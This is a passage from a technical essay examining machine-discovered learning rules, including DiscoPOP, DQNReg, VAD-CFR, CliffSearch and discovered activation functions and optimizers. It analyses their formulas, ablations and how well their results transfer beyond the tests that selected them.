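A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. DiscoPOP is not convex, because the line between its outer points passes through 0.790 at ρ = 0, where the loss is 0.847. As ρ increases, the loss falls until ρ = −2.37, rises until ρ = 1.44 and then keeps falling.

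Training lowers the loss, so the positive slope at ρ = 0 pushes ρ down, towards the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues describe the gradients at this point as negative, but their formula and code both give a positive slope. The push reverses only once training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of 4.2. A pair that followed the slope from the start would end up in the dip at ρ = −2.37, with those odds at about a tenth of their original value.

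The length of the answers may explain why this doesn't ruin the model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if the preferred answer has 200 tokens, making each 0.8% more likely is enough to raise ρ above 1.44. Updates made for other pairs could easily do that by accident, after which the slope points the right way. The team reports no experiment on how pairs get past the hump.

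### Results and failures

The team compared DiscoPOP with DPO on tasks that were not part of the search. In the first three rows, the models answered instructions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and in the last two they summarized forum posts. A language model judged which of two texts was better. Length correction removes the judge's bias towards longer texts.

| Share of comparisons won | DPO | DiscoPOP |
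|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Against GPT-4, length-corrected | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Against the model before preference training, length-corrected | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Against summaries that people had preferred | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| The same, length-corrected | 82.8% | 81.9% |

The first two rows have standard errors of up to a percentage point, and the official DPO model had a win rate of 14.7% in the second. Only the third row clearly separates DiscoPOP from the other losses. DiscoPOP also did well at training a small model to write positive film reviews. With β between 0.025 and 0.1, the model wrote more positive reviews than DPO models did and stayed closer to the reference model.

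The film reviews also exposed two failures. The model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews at β = 0.01, and at β = 2.5 or 5 the loss spiked and the model collapsed. Lu and colleagues point out that the search had used only β = 0.05. GPT-4 had left β out of the sigmoid, which made no difference during the search, but the team put it back in for this experiment.

The formula helps to explain both failures. The hump lies at ρ = 0.072/β, so with β = 0.01 it moves from 1.44 to 7.2. The odds of the preferred answer then have to rise about 1,300-fold before the push changes direction. With β = 2.5, the wrong-way slope at zero is 50 times steeper than in the search. The team also suspects the dip in one case and large gradients in the other. On the five-step test, someone could have predicted these failures from the formula, although nobody seems to have done so.

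### What the dip might be for

Sakana AI, which ran the search with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, says DiscoPOP has "surprising and counterintuitive features". The paper suggests that the dip could add useful randomness or make the model learn the pairs in a helpful order. It also reports that DiscoPOP was the least accurate of four losses at ranking new pairs of answers, even though it produced a good chat model.

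The team tested the idea that the dip catches pairs with doubtful labels. In the film-review data, 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the two turning points. A separate model had rated how positive each review was, and the ratings within these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for all other pairs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports an average difference of 4.09 for the pairs below the dip and 1.14 for those above the hump, but these figures are consistent with the overall average of 3.86 only if they are swapped. The pairs that the model ranks clearly wrong would then be almost as close as those in the dip. Close pairs are hard to rank under any loss, so the test needs a comparison with a model trained by DPO, which the paper doesn't include.

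Two other losses from the same search serve as rough ablations. One, CELL, is always half logistic loss and half exponential loss, which removes the dip. It won only 57.5% of the comparisons against the starting model, so blending the two losses is not enough. The other, PADLL, gets results similar to DiscoPOP's without the dip. It is 0.9 times the DPO loss, halved for pairs with ρ below zero, and its slope always points towards the preferred answer. It won 64.1% of the comparisons against the starting model and did slightly better than DiscoPOP against GPT-4.

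DiscoPOP and PADLL have something else in common. Compared with DPO, both put less pressure on the pairs that the model ranks wrong, relative to those it ranks right. This could help if some labels are mistaken. Dividing each loss's slope at ρ = −10 by its slope at ρ = 10 gives a simple measure of it:

| Loss | Slope at −10 / slope at 10 | Won against the starting model, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
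| PADLL | 0.8 | 64.1% |
| SLiC, a human-designed loss | 1.0 | 59.7% |
| DiscoPOP | 1.0 | 65.2% |
| DPO | 1.6 | 63.3% |
| CELL | 2.3 | 57.5% |

Four of the five losses roughly fit this idea, but SLiC has the same ratio as DiscoPOP and did much worse. SLiC's gradient also drops to zero once ρ reaches 20, which might explain the difference. With only five losses, though, it is easy to find a pattern and then explain away the exception.

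### Later theory

Theorists disagree about whether a loss like this makes sense. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a broad family of preference losses, limits it to curves with a single valley and calls it "nonsensical" to include others. DiscoPOP doesn't qualify, because its curve has a valley at −2.37, then rises and falls again. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases a theory of preference training on models of human choice and concludes that losses need not be convex. But allowing non-convex losses in general doesn't explain why this one should beat DPO.

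*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a new loss from two stated requirements, deliberately using a non-convex function. It cites the losses that GPT-4 wrote as evidence that non-convexity can work, so the unexplained result supports the theory.

Independent replications are hard to find. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists DiscoPOP as a ready-made option in a popular training library but cites only the original results. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* still calls it state-of-the-art.

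### A penalty with a known purpose

Other searches have found losses whose purpose researchers could recognize. One such loss is DQNReg, which is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues evolved it from the loss of DQN, a standard method (*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2021). The search evaluated about 20,000 programs in three days on 300 processors.

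A DQN agent estimates a value *Q* for each action, which is the total future reward it expects after taking that action. The target for *Q* is the reward the agent then receives plus a slightly discounted copy of its highest estimate for the next situation. If δ is *Q* minus this target, the two losses are:

DQN: δ²

DQNReg: δ² + 0.1 · *Q*

The extra term penalizes high estimates. For a fixed target, the loss is lowest where 2δ + 0.1 = 0, so *Q* settles 0.05 below the target. Each estimate is also used to calculate the target for the action before it, so the shortfalls add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total shortfall can reach 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 in a very long task.

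Lower estimates are useful because DQN tends to overestimate action values. If two actions are both worth 1 and the agent estimates them at 0.8 and 1.2, the highest estimate is 1.2, and this error enters the next target. To check whether DQNReg counters this, Co-Reyes and colleagues computed the true values with a hand-written optimal policy. DQN often overestimated these values, while DQNReg's estimates stayed well below them and never converged to them.

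DQNReg matched or beat both DQN and double DQN, a human-designed remedy for overestimation, on all the small control and grid tasks. It also scored higher on four Atari games, which agents play from screen images, although the search had used only simple tasks without images. The best programs in the search all had the form δ² + *k* · *Q*.

This explains the direction of the change, but not why *k* should be 0.1. It also does not show whether lower estimates are the whole benefit. The agent only compares actions, so lowering every estimate equally would not affect its choices. But the penalty applies only to actions the agent has taken, which may make the others look more attractive and encourage exploration. Plots of the estimates cannot separate the two effects.

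Some newer discovered losses turn into known ones as training proceeds. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning methods, reports several winning losses with an extra term that fades during training. Without that term, the loss is clipped double-Q learning, which counters overestimation by using the lower of two estimates.

### From 1,152 weights to two lines

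A discovered rule can become explainable even if it starts out as a neural network. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses two numbers for each action. The advantage *A* measures how much better than average the action turned out, and *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO raises *r* if *A* is positive and lowers it if *A* is negative, but stops once *r* has moved by a set margin.

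The team added a small network to this stopping rule and evolved its 1,152 weights on one task, a simulated four-legged robot. Since the resulting rule depends only on *A* and *r*, they could draw all of it as a heat map of how strongly it pushes *r* up or down. The rule differed from PPO in two regions. If a bad action had already become much less likely, the rule pushed its probability back up. If a good action had become more likely, the rule reduced its push gradually instead of stopping.

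They then wrote a formula with these two features. It subtracts a penalty from the objective *rA*:

penalty = max(0, *x* − *c* · tanh(*x*/*c*))

When the advantage *A* is positive, *x* is (*r* − 1)*A* and *c* is 2; when it is negative, *x* is *A* · log *r* and *c* is 0.6. The function tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and 1. With *A* = −1, the formula lowers an action's probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. With *A* = 1, the upward push at *r* = 3 is still 42% of its initial strength.

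The formula performed as well as the network and beat PPO on most of the simulated robots without retuning. The heat map also showed sharp spikes near *r* = 1. The team tried adding them to the formula, saw no improvement, and left them out as probable artifacts of the network.

Both features keep the agent from concentrating on a few actions too early. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the entropy of the action probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. The entropy stayed well above PPO's throughout training. This purpose was already familiar to engineers, who often add an explicit reward for entropy to encourage exploration.

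*Mirror Learning* (2022) proves that an idealized agent keeps improving under any penalty that is never negative and is flat and zero at *r* = 1. Both the discovered formula and PPO meet these conditions, so the theorem can't explain why the discovered formula does better.

### A rule with no short form

In DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2025, the whole learning rule is a neural network. It determines how the agent updates its choice of actions and a set of predictions whose meaning the designers left open. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule outperformed earlier human-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks such as the dungeon game NetHack.

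Google DeepMind's public code, *DiscoRL*, supplies the rule as a file of trained weights. Google DeepMind reports that the predictions pick up events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in how spread out the agent's action probabilities will be. This only partly describes the information the rule uses, and it doesn't give engineers a formula that could replace the network, like the one the 2022 team had.

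### Why some losses were easier to explain

DiscoPOP remains unexplained even though it has one input and is easier to plot than the 2022 rule, which has two. The researchers who explained DQNReg and the 2022 rule already knew of a problem that the plotted shape could solve, and they could measure a relevant quantity, such as the true value of an action or the entropy of a policy. Nobody has identified a problem in preference training that DiscoPOP's push towards the rejected answer would solve. *AutoPref* (2026), a newer search for preference losses, screens each candidate's behavior before training. If such a screen required the slope at zero to favor the preferred answer, it would reject DiscoPOP and could miss other losses that work for unknown reasons.

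Fast experiments also helped. The 2022 team could train hundreds of agents per minute, so it could test each suspected feature and repeat its comparisons ten times. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) got a similar advantage by searching for preference losses on simulated robots, then transferring the result to language models.

Researchers could test directly whether DiscoPOP's dip matters by replacing the rising part of the curve with a gently falling line, leaving the rest almost unchanged, and training ten models with each version. If both versions did equally well, the dip would be an accident of the search. The 20 training runs would take about a fifth of the computing time that the search used to train its candidates.

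## Do the names and reasons attached to a discovered rule identify what makes it work?

The search that found Lion edited programs at random, so the raw code included no reasons for its lines. Language models write code more like programmers, with descriptive names, comments and often a paragraph on why a change should help. These explanations can be wrong, because a search that uses a language model still keeps programs for their scores, and a wrong comment doesn't lower the score.

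VAD-CFR, short for "volatility-adaptive discounted counterfactual regret minimization", is a good test case because its discoverers later removed its parts one at a time. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found it by using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that solve games with hidden information, such as poker. The volatility tracking it is named for hardly matters on games outside the search.

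### Regret and exploitability

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a point. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1. The regret for an action is the score it would have brought minus the actual score, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching adds up each action's regrets over all steps and plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. So the player next plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

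The opponent adapts in the same way, and the two strategies can cycle. Their averages over all steps still approach the ideal strategy, which plays each action a third of the time.

Exploitability measures how far the players are from that ideal. It is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply. If both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, they tie on average. Either could gain 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points by always choosing paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both players choose each action a third of the time, it is zero.

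Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies this method at every decision point of a larger game, giving more weight to the points that the other players' choices make likely. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the human-designed variant CFR+ comes closer to 1/*T* in practice. In 2015, researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve a two-player form of Texas hold'em with about 3 × 10^17 states.

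### The parts of VAD-CFR

AlphaEvolve started from CFR+ and scored each candidate by its exploitability after 1,000 steps on four small games, two of them forms of poker. The winner matched or beat earlier algorithms on 10 of 11 games. Its main parts are:

| Part | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | Averages the size of recent regrets and shrinks old totals faster when this average is high |
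| Uneven forgetting | At step 1,000, with low volatility, keeps 99.997% of a positive total but only a third of a negative one |
| Boost | Multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1 |
| Projection | Counts the newest regrets a second time, with a weight that fades during the run, then raises the positive results to the power 1.5 |
| Delay | Leaves the first 500 steps out of the average strategy |
| Weighted averaging | Gives more weight to later steps and to steps with large regrets |

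Some of the labels in the code are misleading. The quantity called volatility measures how large the regrets are, not how much they fluctuate. A regret that stayed at exactly 1 would give half the maximum volatility.

The comments on the weighted average also point to the wrong line. At step 1,000, a decision point whose largest regret is 1 gets about 109 times the weight it would get with no regret. This kind of preference is attributed in a comment to a "regret magnitude factor", but that factor raises the weight by only 22%, and another factor halves it. Nearly all of the increase comes from an exponent elsewhere in the formula, which multiplies the weight by 178. The program also caps that exponent at 4, which has no effect because the exponent can never exceed 3.5.

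The condensed code that Li and colleagues print for readers contains a more serious error, which reverses the rule's effect on negative totals. It multiplies an old negative total by (*t*/(*t* + 1))^(−0.1), where *t* is the step number. This factor is slightly more than 1, so negative totals would grow a little at each step. In the full program they shrink by about two thirds.

### What the removals showed

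The team measured each change on a logarithmic scale, where one point is a factor of ten in exploitability. On games that the search had not used, removing volatility tracking, the feature the algorithm is named after, raised exploitability by 0.029 points, or about 7%. Removing the 500-step delay raised it by 2.003 points, or about a hundredfold. Volatility tracking helped much more on the four training games used in the search, where removing it raised exploitability about sevenfold.

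The team then wrote a stripped-down version, WOP-CFR. It keeps the uneven forgetting, the projection and the delay, and weights each later step by the square of its number. It has no volatility tracking, boost or regret-dependent weights. WOP-CFR does better than VAD-CFR on the unseen games and worse on the training games, which suggests that some of the removed parts were fitted to the training games.

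Li and colleagues give a plausible reason for the delay: early strategies are noisy and would distort the average. The idea was not new, since Oskari Tammelin's 2014 description of CFR+ already included an optional averaging delay.

The reason for a delay of 500 steps is less clear. The team points out that the language model generated this number from a prompt that didn't mention the 1,000-step limit, so it couldn't have halved a limit stated there. But the search scored every candidate after 1,000 steps, so it could still select a delay that suited that length. The team reports results only for runs of 1,000 steps and offers no convergence proof. The delay alone would not invalidate ordinary CFR's convergence guarantee, since 500 missing steps matter less as a run gets longer, but a proof for VAD-CFR would have to account for its other changes.

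Reading the code does reveal one failure in advance. A run that stopped after 400 steps would have no average strategy to return.

### A name with one useful word

The same project produced SHOR-PSRO, whose first four letters stand for "smoothed hybrid optimistic regret". In PSRO, each player builds up a collection of strategies. Each round, a solver computes a mixture of the existing strategies, and the method adds a strategy that is a best reply to the opponents' mixture. The discovered solver blends two mixtures, one from regret matching and one that strongly favors whichever strategies currently have the highest payoffs.

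The team first wrote that the blend probably explained the algorithm's speed. Its own ablations contradict this:

| Part removed | Corresponding words | Exploitability on unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture that favors the best-paying strategies | Smoothed, hybrid | About 5% lower |
| Momentum, which extrapolates from recent changes in payoff | Optimistic | About 4% higher |
| Regret matching | Regret | About 19 times as high |

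Even "regret" isn't quite accurate. True regret compares a strategy's payoff with what the player's current mixture earns, but the code compares it with the plain average over all strategies, including those the player never uses. The difference can change the result. Li and colleagues also wrote a minimal solver, PM-PSRO, that keeps this comparison and drops most of the rest. With only two strategies, it always puts all its weight on the one that has paid better so far, whereas regret matching can mix them. They call it "projection matching", which is a better description. Its exploitability is about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's on unseen games and 9% higher on the training games.

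### Predictions made before the test

A wrong name could be harmless if the reasons behind it still helped the search find good changes. In the search that produced VAD-CFR, a random half of the prompts included an instruction for the language model to explain the problem and its rationale before writing any code. Comparing how often prompts with and without this instruction led to an improvement would be an easy way to test whether the reasons helped.

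Smith (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Little Scientist*, using a system in which the language model GLM-4.7 writes algorithms to find short DNA patterns that a given protein binds to. Before writing code, the agent must state a hypothesis and predict a range for the algorithm's score. Afterwards, it must compare the result with the prediction and explain any difference. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way to frame the problem.

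The system found an algorithm called DALE. It was better than the standard tool STREME at telling real binding sequences from shuffled ones, at 0.842 against 0.803 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and it ran 11 times faster. Smith initially credited the scientific method for this success, then removed parts of the method in a preregistered experiment. Each version had ten runs of 15 rounds:

| Version | Mean score after 15 rounds |
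|---|---|
| Minimal prompt with the task, the interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| No hypotheses, predictions or reviews | 0.846 |
| Full method without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full method | 0.794 |

The expected best score from fifteen attempts with no shared memory is 0.846. Together they used about 15 million tokens, compared with 111 million for a run of the full method.

The agent's predictions were poor. In the five versions that required them, between 32% and 61% of the scores fell inside the predicted range. That alone is weak evidence, because a narrow range is easy to miss. But in four of the five versions most of the misses were below the range, so the agent was too optimistic, and its predictions didn't improve during a run. Leaving the predictions out did no detectable harm, though the higher score without them doesn't prove a benefit, because ten runs per version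 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06.

A correct prediction of the score would still not confirm the stated mechanism, since a change can help for another reason. A failed prediction can also lead to a new untested reason. In one of Smith's examples, the agent expected a flexible pattern width to improve the result for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02, but the result fell by 0.03. The agent then attributed the drop to the scoring function penalizing long patterns, which might be right but needs a separate test.

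On a separate benchmark with real genomic sequences, the advantage of the minimal prompt disappeared. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best single attempt 0.876. So the reasons accompanied good programs but weren't necessary for them. This evidence comes from one task and one model, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might make better use of its hypotheses.

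### Theories that evolve with the code

In *CliffSearch*, Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM system of the same name that evolves explanations along with code. Each candidate contains a summary, a written theory and code. A benchmark measures the code's performance, then a language model reads everything and grades the candidate for correctness and originality. A candidate normally has to pass on both to become a parent in a crossover.

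The team also ran the system without the theory file. The table shows the lowest loss among the new candidates that passed review:

| Task | With theory | Without theory |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer for small classification problems, best of four runs | 0.535 | 0.426 |
| Optimizer for a small language model, short prompts | 1.778 | 1.766 |
| The same, detailed prompts | 2.873 | 3.763 |
| Connections between transformer layers | 1.693 | 0.007 |

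Writing a theory gave no consistent advantage. However, the runs without a theory file still required a summary of each candidate's design principles, so the results do not compare having reasons with having none. Each version in the last three rows was also run only once.

The 0.007 is hard to believe. It means the network typically gave a probability of 99.3% to the correct next character in passages of Shakespeare it had not trained on. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text has at least 0.6 bits of uncertainty per character, which is more than 50 times as much. A likely cause is a leak that lets the network see the character it must predict. Mroueh and colleagues instead present the result as a breakthrough based on hyperbolic geometry, and the reviewing model gave the candidate 5 out of 5 for correctness.

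The names in the run with theories are no more informative. Three different candidates called GrassmannianSubspaceRouting had losses of 5.01, 5.52 and 1.69, so the name doesn't identify what made the third one succeed. Another successful candidate, HyperbolicRotationRouting, uses ordinary rotations and has the same name as the failed prototype it came from.

The best GrassmannianSubspaceRouting candidate may have helped simply by slowing the network's fitting to its training data, rather than because squeezing four streams of information into a two-dimensional subspace helps the network generalize, as the theory behind it holds. The unmodified transformer had badly overfitted, so almost anything that slowed the fitting could have helped. Its loss of 4.86 was worse than the 4.17 from guessing uniformly among the text's 65 characters. The documentation of nanoGPT, the training program used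 here, reports a loss of about 1.47 on the same text for an ordinary transformer with a suitable setup.

Mroueh and colleagues acknowledge the overfitting and suggest that the better candidates act as regularizers. They could test the more specific theory by widening the subspace from two dimensions to four, which would remove the bottleneck and leave most of the code unchanged. CliffSearch's loop has no step for such a test. The benchmark measures only the loss, and the reviewer judges the theory by reading it.

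### Ablation as a route to explanation

Supporters of the "few lines of code" reply can answer that wrong names are easy to fix. If a rule is short, researchers can remove each part, see what matters and rename the rule. This works well, within limits. Such ablation showed that two names emphasized the wrong parts and led to two simpler algorithms that do better on unseen games. People simplified Lion in much the same way.

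But the effect of removing a part depends on what remains. The hundredfold worsening from removing the delay was measured in VAD-CFR, which gives extra weight to steps with large regrets, and these are common early in a run. At step 100, if the largest regret is 1, VAD-CFR gives a strategy about 19 times the weight it would get under WOP-CFR, which uses the square of the step number. The delay may therefore protect the average partly from noise and partly from VAD-CFR's own weighting. Removing the delay from WOP-CFR would help to separate these two effects.

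Ablation also does not show why early strategies do harm. They might be bad only during a start-up phase of a few hundred steps. With squared weights, the first 500 steps would make up 12.5% of the average in a run of 1,000 steps but only 0.0125% in a run of 10,000, so the start-up phase would hardly matter in long runs. Or strategies might keep improving throughout the run, in which case leaving out the first half should help at any length.

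Running WOP-CFR for 10,000 steps with delays of 500 and 5,000 would distinguish these accounts. The two versions should do about equally well if only the start-up phase is bad, but the longer delay should do better if strategies keep improving. A language model could propose either account in a comment, which would then be a useful hypothesis to test.

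## Do unexplained rules keep working outside the tests that selected them?

Some parts of VAD-CFR helped only on the games that its search had used, and many candidates in the Lion search kept improving on the proxy task while getting worse on a larger one. Both teams discovered this by running further tests. An engineer who adopts a rule without an explanation can rely only on such tests, and can't tell in advance where the rule will stop working.

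### Activation functions from a very small laboratory

Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to select directly for transfer. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, they used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions that help networks with unfamiliar inputs. They put each candidate into a network with three layers of 64 units and trained it for just 50 steps to imitate a mathematical function, such as a random polynomial or an equation from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They scored the candidate on the network's predictions for inputs outside the training range. For example, a network trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 was tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

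The search started from ReLU and allowed any Python function that didn't need too much arithmetic. A typical run first rediscovered known functions such as Swish, then combined simple functions in new ways. Later candidates used averages over the whole batch instead of treating each number separately, so the output for one example depended on the others processed with it. Scores kept rising, but the team concluded that these elaborate functions had overfitted to the laboratory data.

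The team then tried ten functions in standard networks. Two of the tasks were classifying photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). In CLRS-30, a network learns to imitate classic algorithms on inputs of up to 16 elements and is then tested on inputs of 64. In the last task, a network predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The table gives laboratory losses in thousandths, where lower is better, while higher is better in the other columns.

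| Function | Laboratory test loss | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | HIV molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 0.874 | 0.758 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 0.887 | 0.776 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 0.867 | 0.765 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 0.833 | 0.755 |
| Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating | about 3 | 34.5% | 16.7% | 0.894 | 0.655 |
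| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | about 2 | 22.9% | 0.1% | 0.878 | 0.657 |

Turbulent had the lowest laboratory loss of the six functions that the team compares most closely, less than a third of ReLU's, but its ImageNet accuracy was 12.5 points below ReLU's. The two functions in the last rows had far lower laboratory losses still (averages calculated from the results for four data sets), but they classified only 0.1% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, the same as random guessing among its 1,000 categories. Yet both did well on CLRS-30, which, like the laboratory, tests networks on unfamiliar inputs. Their laboratory success carried over to one kind of task, but the laboratory score could not be used to predict which kind.

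GELUSine, which is GELU(*x*) + 0.1 sin *x*, beat Turbulent on all four tasks. But it was no better overall than plain GELU, which people designed in 2016. It did slightly worse on two tasks, slightly better on one and equally well on ImageNet. The GELU term may be the only part that transferred. The evidence for GELU-Sinc is stronger, with gains on CLRS-30 and the molecules and a small loss on ImageNet, but the team doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs.

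### Explanations that the code does not support

In the code that Vitvitskyi and colleagues print, only Turbulent uses the batch, although they attribute the failures on photographs to functions that do. The two functions in the last rows of the table combine different features of the same example. Quaternion-Inspired treats each number separately, as GELU does, and reached only 51.4% on CIFAR-10. Turbulent may also have failed because its main term grows only logarithmically. An input of 10 gives about 1.8, whereas GELU gives 10. Replacing the batch averages with constants and training again would show which of the two causes the failure.

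The team also conjectures that the sine helps because it repeats, which might let a network store information about its training data in the wave and retrieve it for unfamiliar inputs. In two accompanying checks, the team found that the numbers entering the activation function ranged from about −2 to 2, which it considers wide enough for the wave to matter, and that the constant 0.1 did better on the laboratory data than most random alternatives.

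Neither check tests the conjecture, and the first one counts against it. A sine wave repeats every 6.28 units, so it can't repeat within a range 4 units wide. GELUSine's loss was also 23% to 41% lower than GELU's on each laboratory data set, including two sets of polynomials, which have no repeating pattern to extrapolate. A direct test would keep the sine between −1.57 and 1.57, where it rises, and hold it constant outside that range. If repetition matters, this version should do worse than GELUSine.

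The conjecture fits GELU-Sinc better. Its formula is GELU(*x*) · (1 + sin(π*x*)/(2π*x*)), and for large positive *x* the extra term is close to sin(π*x*)/(2π), a wave that repeats every 2 units. The wave keeps a height of about 0.16 for all large positive inputs and becomes small only relative to the output, contrary to a comment in the code that the oscillation stays near zero.

The longer functions have more elaborate names and theories. "Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion" simulates two coupled chaotic systems for ten rounds each time it processes a number, and it ran out of memory on three of the four standard tasks. According to its comments, it silences a unit when inputs are unfamiliar, which it is supposed to detect from their large magnitude. But some laboratory tests used training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. The team told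 the language model to justify every proposal theoretically, and concedes that these justifications can be questionable but values them as hypotheses.

### Optimizers under equal tuning

A new optimizer's speed-up usually means how many times as much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times or more and traces many of them to badly tuned baselines. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

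They then tuned eleven optimizers, including Lion and Muon, with the same care. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss and repeated this until no change helped. No optimizer's speed-up over AdamW exceeded a factor of 1.4. Muon's was about 1.3 to 1.4 in the smaller models but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights, where Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores (66.98 against AdamW's 67.15).

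Lion, the only optimizer in the group found by program search, was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing the two at the same value would be unfair to one of them.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They expected Lion to do badly with small batches, because noise in a gradient can flip its sign, and it did. With batches of 262,000 tokens, Lion overtook AdamW in a model with 124 million weights. But at 720 million weights it fell behind again, even with batches of a million tokens. The noise explanation correctly predicted the effect of batch size but didn't predict the effect of model size.

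This result is hard to reconcile with Lion's original tests, in which it matched Adafactor's perplexity in models with up to 7.5 billion weights. Those tests used Adafactor as the baseline instead of AdamW, which may explain part of the conflict, and differences in tuning may explain the rest.

### A theory that restored a speed-up

Muon's advantage may shrink because tuning large models thoroughly takes too much compute, so engineers adjust settings found on small ones. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider. Their principle is that a training step should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

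AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all its inputs, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so a layer with twice as many inputs changes its output twice as much. Halving the learning rate compensates for this. Muon instead limits the effect of the whole matrix of changes. For a square matrix, Muon's learning rate should therefore stay the same as the network grows, and an engineer who halved it, as they would with AdamW, would make Muon's updates too small.

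Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when learning rates were scaled in this way and weight decay was set in inverse proportion to width. With the wrong scaling, the speed-up quickly vanished. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated computation.

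The team had to supplement the theory with experiments. The theory describes very wide networks. At realistic widths, the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers until the team added further corrections. The rule for weight decay came from earlier work, and the team's tests showed that it was close to the best.

Results from larger models favor Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report that Muon and SOAP consistently outperformed AdamW in NVIDIA's experiments, which included models with up to 72 billion weights and used up to trillions of tokens. AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with up to 100 million tokens per batch. SOAP was stable only after a fix. It relies on running estimates of how the gradients in a weight matrix are related. With large batches, these estimates lagged behind the current gradients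 and caused sudden jumps in the loss. Updating the estimates at every step and using a better method to calculate them removed the jumps.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found that MuonH, a new variant of Muon, kept a speed-up of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure training time or tokens. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured training time on small models and found Muon faster on images and AdamW faster on language. The standard implementation of Muon spent more than half the training time computing its updates. Wen and colleagues counted tokens instead, arguing that better implementations cut this overhead to under 10%.

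### Changes to the transformer

Researchers had run into the same problem with network architectures. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained each on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did were small, used more weights or computation, or originated in that same codebase.

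To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 changes to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and none matched the ordinary transformer. The team concluded that many changes probably depend on details of the software and tasks their inventors used to test them.

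Two of the changes came from automated searches, and both had slightly worse loss than the baseline's 1.838. Swish had 1.847, and the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had developed from the original design, had 1.863. SwiGLU did much better at 1.789. A gate with no activation function reached 1.798, about 80% of SwiGLU's improvement, which supports the earlier finding that the multiplication matters more than the discovered function. However, this was not an independent test of SwiGLU, because Shazeer was on the team and the model was the same kind as in the original experiment.

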